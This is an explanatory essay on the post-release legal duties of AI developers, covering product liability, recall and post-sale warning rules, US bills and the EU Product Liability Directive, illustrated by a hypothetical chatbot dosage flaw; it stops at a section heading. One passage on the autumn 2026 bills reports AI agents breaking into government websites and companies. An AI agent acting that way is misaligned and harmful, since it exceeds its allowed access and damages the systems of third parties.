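# Duties of AI developers after a model is released, and their effect on investment in safety

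## What a developer can still do after release, and when the law judges a product

Post-release duties are the legal obligations that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model may owe once the model is in public use. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides to release it. These duties might require the company to monitor the model's behavior, warn people of dangers, correct flaws, or withdraw the model. Lawmakers and legal scholars disagree about whether developers should owe such duties at all. The alternative is an older and simpler rule that makes the developer liable only for the state of the model on the day it was released. The two rules give a company different reasons to spend money on safety, and to spend it at different times.

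### Release and the four things a developer can do afterwards

A version of a model is released when its developer first makes it available outside the company. Developers replace their models often, and each new version has its own release date.

What the developer can do after release depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, for example, machines in a data centre compute the answer and send it back, so the user never holds a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine the model's output. Anyone can then download, run, copy or alter the model. People often use both kinds through a deployer, a business or person that uses the model or builds it into a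 service, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website.

After release, a developer can monitor a model, warn its users, patch it or withdraw it. Makers of other products already do all of this, and Peck's *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* gives several examples. Monitoring means gathering information about how a product behaves in use, as drug companies do when they compile reports of side effects. Warning means telling users about a danger, as drug companies do when they add a newly discovered side effect to a label. Patching means changing a product after release to remove or reduce a flaw. Microsoft patches Windows overnight, for example, and the owner may notice only that the computer has restarted.

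Withdrawal means taking the product away. In 2019 Microsoft closed its e-book business, deleted the books from customers' devices and refunded their money. A developer that withdraws one version of a model can replace it with an earlier one, which engineers call a rollback. "Recall" is the usual word for cars and medicines, and it covers repair as well as removal. For example, after two researchers took control of a Jeep on a public highway in 2015, Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars to make their software more secure.

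The developer of a hosted model can do all four things from its own offices. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning or a corrected version, but it cannot make people switch to the corrected version or see what they do with the copies they have downloaded.

### How product liability works

Product liability is the branch of law under which people sue for harm that defective products caused. In the United States the state courts have made most of it. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the courts' rules in works called Restatements, which bind nobody but which courts often adopt. The key passages appear in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free law textbook. Under the Restatement of 1998, a product can have three kinds of defect:

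- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. One bottle in a batch has a hairline crack and explodes.
- A design defect lies in the blueprint, so that every unit has it. The injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Copies of an AI model are identical, so manufacturing defects should be rare. Most complaints about a model will concern its design or the warnings that came with it.

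The law also has to settle how much a maker's care counts. Under negligence, a maker pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm from a defect however careful it was. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how American courts came to accept strict liability in the twentieth century, as mass production left the evidence of what went wrong inside factories that customers never saw. Makers could also spread the cost of accidents through insurance or slightly higher prices.

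In practice, American courts apply full strict liability mainly to manufacturing defects. In design cases, most weigh the product's benefits against its risks, and in warning cases they consider whether the warnings were reasonable. A developer whose model's design hurt someone would therefore face a standard close to negligence, even if the claim is called strict liability.

European law is stricter on paper. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the injured person need not show that the maker was at fault. But under the state-of-the-art defence, the maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge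 accessible to anyone, so a company cannot defend itself by showing only that it did not know of the defect. The American rules on design have a similar result because they cover only foreseeable risks. The alternative design must also be one that the maker could reasonably have adopted when it sold the product, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*.

### Why the date matters

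All of these tests apply as of a particular date, traditionally the date of sale. Under the Restatement, a product is defective if it has one of the three defects "at the time of sale or distribution".

A Texas case in the CALI chapter illustrates the rule. Tiburicio Ledesma bought a new Ford pickup in March 1999 and crashed it in June, after about 4,100 miles. He blamed a defect in the rear axle assembly, while Ford argued that the collision had broken the axle. The trial judge asked the jurors whether the truck had a manufacturing defect "at the time it left Ford's possession", and they sided with Ledesma. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told them that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from Ford's specifications. The question concerned the truck's condition when it left Ford, not what Ford did between then and the crash. That seems natural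 for a pickup, since Ford could do little to that truck after selling it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a hosted chatbot on 1 March after careful testing. At the start of June, pharmacists notice that in very long conversations the chatbot sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names and gives a dose ten times too high. No test known in March would have exposed the flaw. The pharmacists tell the developer, whose engineers could patch it within a week, but the company is busy with its next model and does nothing. The chatbot's advice poisons one patient in April and another in August.

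If the law judges the chatbot as it stood on 1 March, both patients lose, because nobody could have found the flaw by then. The August patient loses even though the developer had known about the flaw for two months when that patient fell ill. If the law instead takes into account what the developer knew and could do up to the moment of harm, the April patient still loses but the August patient has a strong claim.

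If instead two more weeks of ordinary testing would have exposed the flaw in February, both patients should win under either rule. So the choice of date matters most for flaws that a careful developer could not have found before release, and much of the disagreement depends on how common those flaws are.

The date also matters when the developer introduces the flaw later, say in an update in May. The developer would be excused if the law considered only the original release, but not if it counted each significant update as a new release. European law takes roughly the second approach to substantial modifications.

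### A product that never leaves its maker

The date of sale made sense as a cut-off because that was when the maker lost control of the product. Peck argues that this assumption fails for products that stay permanently connected to their maker. They send data back and receive updates that change how they work, so in effect the maker never loses control of them. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, Tesla remotely lifted a software limit on some customers' batteries, which lengthened their cars' range. Peck suggests that if Tesla had chosen not to do this, a driver stranded in the storm as a result might have had a case.

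Buyers still have physical possession of their cars and tractors, though. Peck's point applies most fully to a hosted model, because the developer keeps the only copy and computes every answer itself. In the invented case, the chatbot that harmed the August patient was running on the developer's machines two months after the developer had learned of the flaw. An open-weight model is more like Ledesma's truck. Once people have downloaded it, the developer has lost most of its control, so judging the model as of its release makes about as much sense as it does for other goods.

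American law partly addresses dangers discovered after a sale through the post-sale duty to warn, which requires the seller to tell users about them. This was a minority rule when the Restatement (Third) of Torts adopted it in 1998. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts judge a product as of the date it left the maker's control, and a maker that can still supply updates still has control.

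### Whether an AI model is a product at all

Strict liability for defects applies to products and generally not to services. Courts made this distinction partly to protect doctors, architects and other professionals who sell their judgement. AI models do not fit easily into either category.

The European Union's 2024 directive settles most of the question by treating software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that. The 1985 directive still governs older products. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside commercial activity. Some open-weight models may qualify, but probably not those with licences that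 restrict how people use them. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

American courts disagree about when an app counts as a product. The defence lawyers Segura and Lanphear, in a survey from July 2025, found three approaches. A federal court in California, hearing claims that social media had addicted children, asked whether each feature of the platforms resembled a physical product. A federal court in Florida treated the dating app Grindr as a product as a whole, because the company had designed it for a mass market and made money from it. The same Florida court took a third approach in Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had become addicted to a chatbot app. The court let the claim proceed in May 2025, treating the app as a product to the extent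 that the defect lies in its design and not in the ideas it expresses, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains in *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

All three decisions settled only whether a case could go forward, before either side had presented its full evidence. A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion about social media, reasoning that product liability assumes a product that doesn't change.

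Developers still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. Google argued in May 2026 that chatbots' changing output is not suited to product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In another group of cases, OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", the National Law Review reported.

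If the courts accept that description and treat the model as a service, developers will escape strict liability, but courts may still judge what they do after release. A court judges a service by whether the provider acted reasonably in the circumstances. Because a company that provides a service is acting every day, a judge could examine the developer's conduct in August as readily as its conduct in March.

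Sharkey proposes that courts ask whether something is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm, rather than whether it is a physical object. Under that test, ChatGPT would be a product, while a system tuned to a single law firm's work might be a service. Congress could also decide the matter. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

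### Two kinds of spending, and three positions

Liability is meant to change behaviour as well as to compensate victims. In the standard theory, which Sharkey sets out, the prospect of paying damages leads a company to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. An AI developer can take such precautions both before and after release.

Care before release is everything the developer spends to make a version safe before outsiders use it. It includes choosing the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, paying testers to provoke failures (red-teaming), and accepting a delay when the tests go badly. Correction after release covers the staff who read incident reports, the systems that scan conversations for problems, the engineers who write patches, and the revenue the company loses if it withdraws a model.

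Suppose the dosage flaw poisons ten people a month and the chatbot stays in service for a year. Testing that catches the flaw in February, before release, spares all 120 people. Monitoring that catches it at the start of June, with an immediate patch, spares 90. Testing prevents more harm when it works, but testers have to guess what users will do, while people monitoring a released model can see what they actually do. Drug regulation relies on both for this reason. Companies run trials before approval, and monitoring continues afterward because new risks come to light when a larger and more varied population takes the drug.

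There are three positions on which spending the law should require. The first is that a developer should be responsible only for the state of its model at release, judged by what anyone could have known then. The second is that it should have a continuing duty to the people its model may harm, who could sue if it failed to monitor the model, warn them about it, patch it or withdraw it. The third is that it should owe its duties after release to a regulator, which could demand reports and order corrections whether or not anybody had sued.

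## The case for judging the developer only at release

American courts already judge most makers roughly this way. They ask whether a product was defective when the maker sold it, and under section 11 of the 1998 Restatement the seller generally has no duty to recall it later. The seller can be liable for failing to recall it only if a government body ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or if the seller chose to start one. In both cases the injured person also has to show that the seller handled the recall unreasonably.

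Bexis, who blogs from the defence side of product litigation, cites decisions rejecting a general duty to recall under the laws of more than thirty states. The products include forklifts, motorcycle helmets, prescription drugs and a baby swing. In Adams v. Genie Industries (2010), the plaintiff argued that the company should have recalled a lift truck for the same reasons it should never have sold it. New York's highest court saw no justification for a second duty on those facts, since someone hurt by a product that was defective when sold can already sue over the sale.

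A duty to recall matters mainly when the danger is discovered after release. An Illinois appeals court objected in Modelski v. Navistar (1999) that such a duty would make manufacturers guarantee that their old products always met current safety standards.

### Reasons for a fixed date

The Restatement's commentary defends section 11 partly by arguing that makers would face incalculable costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall the previous version. AI developers release new versions more often than car makers do, and a new version often corrects failings in the last one. If each correction were a reason to sue over the older version, a developer might hesitate to announce corrections.

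The commentary also holds that government agencies are better placed than courts to gather the facts that a recall decision needs. In Ramirez v. Plough (1993), the California Supreme Court refused to hold a drug company liable for leaving an over-the-counter medicine on the market. A few studies had pointed to a risk, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted more research and thought that warnings would protect the public in the meantime. The court was not bound by the FDA's view but gave it serious weight. The same concern applies to a chatbot, because a jury hearing one overdose case sees the patient but not the people who get useful answers from the same model, or the deployers whose services would stop working if the developer withdrew it.

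A further argument is that a fixed date makes a developer's liability easier to predict and insure. An insurer can look at the model, the test results and the published research on the day of release and estimate what might go wrong. Under a continuing duty, liability would also depend on the developer's conduct for years afterwards, judged by standards that nobody has yet written.

Tying the inquiry to the release date also guards against hindsight by making the jury consider the testers' position instead of its own. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar asked in the title of a 1998 article whether products liability should be based on hindsight. Suppose that a jury hears the dosage case in 2028. The jurors know which conversations produced the wrong dose, so the flaw looks obvious. But in February the testers had a practically endless number of possible conversations to try, and no particular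 reason to try those.

Finally, release-time liability presses the developer to take care in deciding whether to release, a decision it controls completely. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* gives this aim for the AI LEAD Act, which is meant to have companies design their systems safely rather than rush them to market. Under release-time liability, a later patch does not excuse a careless release. If ordinary testing would have exposed the dosage flaw, the developer owes damages to the thirty people poisoned in the first three months, however quickly it patches the model in June. For an open-weight model, release is also the last moment at which the developer controls every copy. Defenders of the rule fear that a developer who expects to fix things later will test less beforehand, a concern economists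 have examined with formal models.

Some of these arguments are much stronger than others when the product is a hosted model. In Ford Motor Co. v. Reese (2009), a Georgia appeals court stressed the enormous cost of finding, recalling and replacing mass-market goods. Hosting removes nearly all of that cost, because the developer knows where the model is. Judging the developer only at release also puts no pressure on it, before or after release, to deal with flaws that nobody could have found in time.

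### The AI LEAD Act, clause by clause

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court, mostly on the terms of the Restatement. Under section 101 of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), an injured person can win on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not take reasonable care over the design.
- The developer did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
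- The product did not live up to an express promise by the developer.
- The product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition "at the time of sale or distribution".

To establish a design defect, the claimant has to prove that, at the time of sale or distribution, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product unsafe. The claimant need not offer an alternative if the design is so bad that it is "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind. A product that breaks an applicable safety rule counts as defective, but obeying the rules is not a complete defence.

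In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant must prove that when the product "left the developer's control", the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it with the scientific knowledge available then. The bill does not require a developer to warn people about a danger that it discovers later.

Under the grounds discussed so far, both patients in the dosage example would lose, because nobody could have known about the flaw on 1 March. The fourth ground may change that, because it makes the developer strictly liable for a product that was defective when distributed, even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The dosage flaw was already in the model on 1 March. The requirement to prove an alternative design refers to the first ground, about reasonable care, not the fourth. If courts read the bill literally, both patients could therefore win without showing that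 anybody could have foreseen the danger. But American courts usually apply the alternative-design test to every design case, and if they do so here, both patients would lose. So the bill fixes the date at which a court examines the product but leaves it unclear whether the same date limits what the developer is supposed to have known.

Several other clauses make the bill unsuitable for someone who mainly wants predictability. A person would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, with no outer limit. The Act would cover lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm happened earlier. States could keep or pass stronger protections. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive the right to sue or to limit their liability unreasonably. Because claimants could ask for an injunction, a court might be able to order a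 developer to change a model that is still in use, which comes close to the judge-made recall that section 11 rules out.

A deployer, such as a bank that licenses a chatbot, is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the model or deliberately misuses it. However, it may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts.

### When a hosted model is sold

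The bill defines neither "sale or distribution" nor the moment when a product leaves its developer's control. These omissions matter little for a pickup truck, but the outcome of a case can depend on them when the product is a hosted model, which may change every week.

Suppose the developer in the dosage example updates its chatbot every Monday, and no update affects the flaw. If only the first release, on 1 March, counts as distribution, the developer's ignorance of the flaw on that day protects it from then on, at least in claims about careless design and warnings. But that reading would also excuse a flaw added in May, which the sponsors can't have intended.

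If each update counts as a new distribution, the August patient has a good claim, though the April patient would still lose. The developer had shipped the version that gave the August patient the wrong dose only a few days earlier, when it had already known about the flaw for two months and could have included a patch.

A court might instead follow the practice for cars, where each vehicle has its own date of sale. Then a person who opened an account in July could sue and a person who opened one in March could not, even if both typed the same question on the same afternoon and got the same wrong answer. Or a court might decide that the developer distributes something each time its computers produce an answer. The date of sale would then always be the date of harm, and release-time liability would become a continuing duty that no legislature had voted for.

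The phrase about control is even harder to apply, because a hosted model never leaves its developer's control. A developer could argue that a claimant can therefore never prove what the developer knew when the model left its control. A claimant could reply that control lasts until the answer reaches the user, so everything the developer had learned by then should count. The European rule on updates is closer to the claimant's position.

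Someone who favours release-time liability should probably accept that each version is a new release. Developers would still know in advance which dates a court would judge their conduct by, and they could not keep shipping a known flaw in new versions without risking liability. But a developer could avoid a new date by not shipping anything. A company that learned of the dosage flaw in June would be safest legally if it left the model unchanged, and its users would then miss out on other improvements too. Competition would often make that too expensive. Competition would do less to protect people who depend on an old version that the developer keeps running for a few business customers.

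### Illinois and the RISE Act

Two Illinois senators introduced bills with the same provisions on 5 February 2026. Rachel Ventura introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), SB 3502, and Mary Edly-Allen introduced its *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), SB 3590. Both are clearer about timing than the federal bill. In a design case, the plaintiff must prove that, when the product left the developer's control, the developer knew or should have known of the danger and a feasible alternative design existed. A flaw that nobody could have found by then would not support a design claim.

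The bills define design broadly enough to include unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in a product. A developer therefore could not argue that it never designed a dangerous ability that emerged in training, though it could still argue that it had no way of knowing about the ability. The alternative design can also be a different "product release", meaning a different way of making the model available to users. A plaintiff could argue that the developer should have limited who could use the model, or hosted it instead of publishing its parameters, and a court can find the release decision itself unreasonable.

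Courts would also presume that a product is not defective if the developer had, among other steps, tested it in line with industry practice, disclosed its risks and kept a data sheet on its training and red-teaming. The plaintiff could rebut the presumption.

The Illinois bills join careless design, careless warnings and careless promises with an "and", whereas the federal bill lists its grounds with an "or". Read literally, the Illinois wording would require a plaintiff to prove all three to win anything, so it would probably not last. The Illinois bills would also leave existing product liability law in place, but according to Bexis, that law recognises neither a duty to recall nor a duty to warn after a sale. An injured person in Illinois would therefore have little else to rely on for dangers discovered late.

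U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) would protect developers more directly. If a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used an AI product while serving a client, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors. In return, the developer would have to publish and update the model specification and a model card, which describes the model's training data, tests and known limits. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

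The bill shields developers from liability but also gives them a modest duty after release. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. If it misses the deadline and somebody is harmed as a result, it loses immunity for that harm, but the claimant would still need to win under ordinary law to recover damages.

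Suppose the August patient's doctor had relied on the chatbot. The developer learned of the flaw at the start of June, so it had until early July to tell professionals about it or lose its protection. If it added a line to the documentation and left the flaw in place, it would probably keep the protection, unless a court found that reckless. The bill thus gives a developer a reason to spend money on finding and documenting its model's flaws, but not on fixing them. It also gives the developer a reason not to look for flaws, since the 30 days start only on discovery.

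### The bills of autumn 2026

Hawley has since backed a bill that treats developers differently. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill followed reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into government websites and outside companies. Hawley announced it on 29 September 2026 and argued for it at a Senate hearing the next day, saying that an agent is a product and that whoever makes it recklessly should pay for the damage. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to go further and adopt strict liability.

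By 1 October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

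That test isn't tied to the release date. A developer could lack safeguards, or learn what its agent can do, at any time. On the most natural reading, a court would look at what the developer knew and did up to the time of the attack. If so, Hawley has sponsored two bills within about a year, one that judges developers mainly at release and one that doesn't.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are those who never dealt with the developer, such as a hospital whose systems were damaged by someone else's AI agent. Press accounts of the draft describe who could sue, but not the date as of which a court would judge the developer. An earlier Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, is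 similarly unclear. It would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), but a harm that nobody could foresee at release may be foreseeable three months later.

Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability and other AI subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). So the date at which developers will be judged is still undecided, and it may well depend on wording that few people notice.

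### Ball's proposal to use contracts

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would take most of these disputes away from the courts. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that software has grown so fast in America partly because its makers are hard to sue. Companies sell it "as is", under terms that disclaim nearly everything. Ball doubts that this protection will last for AI and does not think it necessarily should. But Ball considers product liability suits a kind of lottery in which only a few injured people win large sums.

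Under the proposal, a contract would govern each commercial use of an AI agent. AI systems acting for the two sides would negotiate it quickly, with prices based on estimates of the risk. The developer might promise a florist to cover millions of dollars in losses, while a hospital would probably have to bear more of the risk itself. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models. In exchange, the developer would get a shield against tort claims, which are lawsuits for harm that do not depend on a contract.

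Another way to settle liability in advance is to let the parties decide who pays if something goes wrong. A customer that wanted monitoring and quick patches could pay for them. A hospital might well insist on both, while a florist would save the money. This flexibility is attractive because no single legal duty would suit both customers.

Ball also describes two compromises that rely on more familiar law. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. Or an industry body could write best practices that protect companies from negligence suits if they follow them, while companies that chose not to could still be sued. Ball's (2025) draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would instead keep the common law, the rules that judges make case by case, as a way of holding developers to account, and add transparency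 duties and a three-year national "learning period".

A reader of the newsletter objected that contracts bind only the people who sign them, and many victims of AI will have signed nothing. Ball answers that the contracts could include payments to bystanders. But a developer and its customer have little reason to spend money on strangers who have lost the right to sue them. Legislators would have to require the payments and decide which harms qualify and how much to pay, which is most of what liability law already does. Ball concedes that the plan probably would not cover catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic, but believes that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent those anyway.

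### Dangers that nobody could have known about

The main objection to release-time liability is that victims bear the loss when a danger was undiscoverable at release. Defenders can reply that damages can't prevent such harm, because a company cannot take precautions against a danger no one could have known about. Damages would only move the loss from the victim to the company, and health or accident insurance can cover it without years of litigation.

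The reply is sound if the flaw was undiscoverable. But what a company can discover depends partly on how hard it looks. A developer that spends twice as much on testing will know about more flaws, and a judge will struggle to say afterwards how much testing was reasonable. Strict liability avoids that question, because the developer pays for the flaw either way and can decide how much testing is worthwhile. A legislature could adopt strict liability and still judge the developer only at release, by asking whether the flaw was in the model on that day. The fourth ground in the AI LEAD Act may do this. The rule would lose some of the predictability that made the fixed date attractive, since insurers would have to cover flaws they have no way of estimating.

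The August patient is a harder case for this view, because by August the danger was known. Defenders can point to section 11, which makes a developer liable if it mishandles a recall ordered by an agency. That helps only if some agency has the power to order the recall of a model. Senate negotiators were working on a similar power in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Without such an agency, section 11 gives developers a reason not to withdraw a flawed model, because they may be liable if they do it badly but not if they do nothing.

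For an open-weight model, the defenders still have a good answer, since a court could reasonably expect little of a developer that cannot retrieve the copies. For a hosted model, most of their reasons no longer apply by August. The developer does not have to find or ship anything, and the jury does not need hindsight, because the pharmacists' message is dated June. The remaining concern is that a court would handle the decision badly and order a company to withdraw a model that does more good than harm. That is a reason to be careful about withdrawal orders, but a much weaker reason to excuse a company that had two months to do a week's work.

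## The case for a continuing duty owed to people who may be harmed

The August patient's complaint is that the developer knew of the dosage flaw in June and July and did nothing. A continuing duty would turn that complaint into a legal claim. The developer would have to take reasonable care for as long as people used its model, and anyone injured because it failed to do so could sue.

Supporters of this view point out that many dangers come to light only in use. The developer usually learns of them first, because it receives the complaints and because conversations with a hosted model pass through its computers. A patient who gets a wrong dose cannot know that other people did too, and a bank that uses the model sees only what happens to its own customers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures, the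 *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill includes a finding that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

The developer is also the only one who can correct a hosted model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whereas any competent mechanic can replace a bad axle on a car.

In a hypothetical case, each poisoning costs the victim $50,000 and a patch costs the developer $100,000. If the developer leaves the flaw in place from June to the end of February, ninety more people are poisoned, at a total cost of $4.5 million. Under release-time liability the developer owes none of that, because nobody could have found the flaw before release, so it has no legal reason to spend the $100,000. Under a continuing duty, patching is far cheaper than paying for the harm. The developer might patch anyway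 to protect its reputation, but that reason is weak if nobody outside the company knows about the flaw.

### The four conditions in section 10

American courts have enforced a limited version of this duty since at least 1959. In that year the Michigan Supreme Court held, in a case about defective brakes, that General Motors had to warn of a hidden defect it discovered shortly after putting the car on the market. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts now sets out the post-sale duty to warn in general terms. A seller is liable if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning after the sale. Judge Lally-Green of the Pennsylvania Superior Court quoted the four conditions in a 1999 decision, and the injured person has to establish all of them:

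- The seller is aware of a substantial risk of harm from the product, or ought to be.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

These conditions spare a maker that would have to trace old machines through second-hand owners. A hosted chatbot has no such owners, and the developer in the dosage example knew of the danger in June, had its users' email addresses and could have put a notice above the text box for almost nothing. The August patient would therefore have a strong claim. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to meet the second condition, because people pass on copies without telling the developer.

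The commentary to section 10 sets an objective standard, as in negligence, so a developer can't escape the duty by leaving complaints unread. The section gives no guidance, however, on how hard a developer must look for problems. Under the commentary, the duty also applies whether or not the product was defective when sold. This matters for AI because a model's answers can become wrong as the world changes. Suppose a drug regulator halves the maximum dose of a medicine in July after new research, and a chatbot trained on older text keeps recommending the old dose. Although the model had no flaw when it was released, its developer may have to warn people by August under section 10.

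### Which states have adopted it

The Pennsylvania court refused to adopt section 10 for that reason. A worker had died after a valve burst and released ammonia from an industrial freezer that the Frick Company sold in 1964. Other manufacturers had begun fitting safety devices in the 1980s, and the worker's mother argued that Frick should have told its old customers about them. The court held that Pennsylvania law requires a defect at the time of sale, and that section 10 would bring negligence into strict liability, which the state's highest court had forbidden.

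Even so, Pennsylvania already had a narrower duty. Its highest court had held a helicopter maker liable because the company learned that an engine's oil pump had been defective from the start and did not tell the owner. The August patient might win under that rule, since the dosage flaw was in the model on 1 March, but someone who followed the outdated July dose would probably lose.

According to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), many states now recognise some form of the duty through court decisions, statutes or both. Courts in New York, Minnesota and Massachusetts have recognised it. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains that New Jersey's product liability statute covers dangers that a maker discovers, or should discover, after the product leaves its control. According to LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, Iowa's highest court adopted the section 10 test and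 ruled that a judge must give jurors its specific factors, because a general instruction about reasonableness would not guide them properly.

### The cultivator that needed a warning

The same manufacturer had lost part of an earlier case in the Supreme Court of Kansas, and the facts resemble the dosage example. *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993) concerned a field cultivator, a farm machine 28 feet wide with two wings that fold upright. Ryan Patton's father had bought it in 1977. In April 1990, Patton replaced a hydraulic cylinder on a raised wing, stood under it and pulled out the lock pin, and the wing fell on him.

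Hutchinson Wil-Rich had known of no such accidents in 1977, but similar ones had happened since about 1983. In October 1983 its competitor Deere & Company began a mandatory safety programme for its own cultivators of this type. A Hutchinson Wil-Rich vice president learned of the programme some years later and thought that not retrofitting the company's machines was an acceptable risk. Sending a warning would have been fairly easy, because the dealership kept a list of its customers and had repaired this machine's hydraulic cylinders in 1987.

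A federal court asked the Kansas Supreme Court what duties state law imposes on a manufacturer after a sale. The Kansas court held that if a manufacturer discovers a life-threatening hazard that was present when the product was made but could not have been foreseen when it was sold, it must take reasonable steps, within a reasonable time, to warn the buyers it can identify. A judge or jury should weigh, among other factors, how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people are at risk, what it would cost to find them, and what else the manufacturer has done to correct the problem. The manufacturer has no duty to tell past customers about every safety improvement.

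The court refused to require a retrofit or a recall. It left those decisions to legislatures and agencies, which it thought better able to weigh the cost of locating, recalling and retrofitting products.

That reasoning made sense for machines scattered across farms, but a patch to a hosted model may cost little more than a well-written warning. A law that requires only a warning also gives the developer a reason to choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a notice about drug doses would prevent half the poisonings. The developer could post it, meet its duty and leave the flaw in place, and five people a month would still be poisoned. Deere's programme shows that some companies go further than the law requires, but Hutchinson Wil-Rich did nothing for years, with the same kind of machine and much the same information.

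### How the European directive moves the date

European lawmakers have gone further than any of these courts. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed this date by one day). A developer that substantially modifies an older model after that date will probably bring it under the new rules, because the law treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

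A court must consider when a product left its maker's control, and a maker that can still supply updates still has control. The developer of a hosted chatbot therefore keeps control until it shuts the chatbot down, and a court can ask what safety people were entitled to expect in August. The court must also consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release.

The European Union adds in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This rules out the cheap option, available under the Kansas rule, of issuing a warning instead of fixing the flaw. A developer that posted a notice about doses but left the flaw in place would still have to pay the people who missed the notice.

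A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence for software within the maker's control, including when the product is defective because it lacks an update "necessary to maintain safety". The person who took the outdated July dose could rely on that clause. The developer would have to argue that the chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, which would be difficult once the regulator had announced the lower dose.

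The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, as its recitals make clear. Other European laws do impose such duties, including the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Under the directive, a developer can leave a flaw unfixed if it is willing to pay for the harm, and economists would expect it to patch the flaw whenever that costs less. The developer is also not liable for a missing update that it supplied but the owner failed to install. This protects open-weight developers who publish a corrected model and gives them a reason to do so promptly.

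### What counts as undiscoverable

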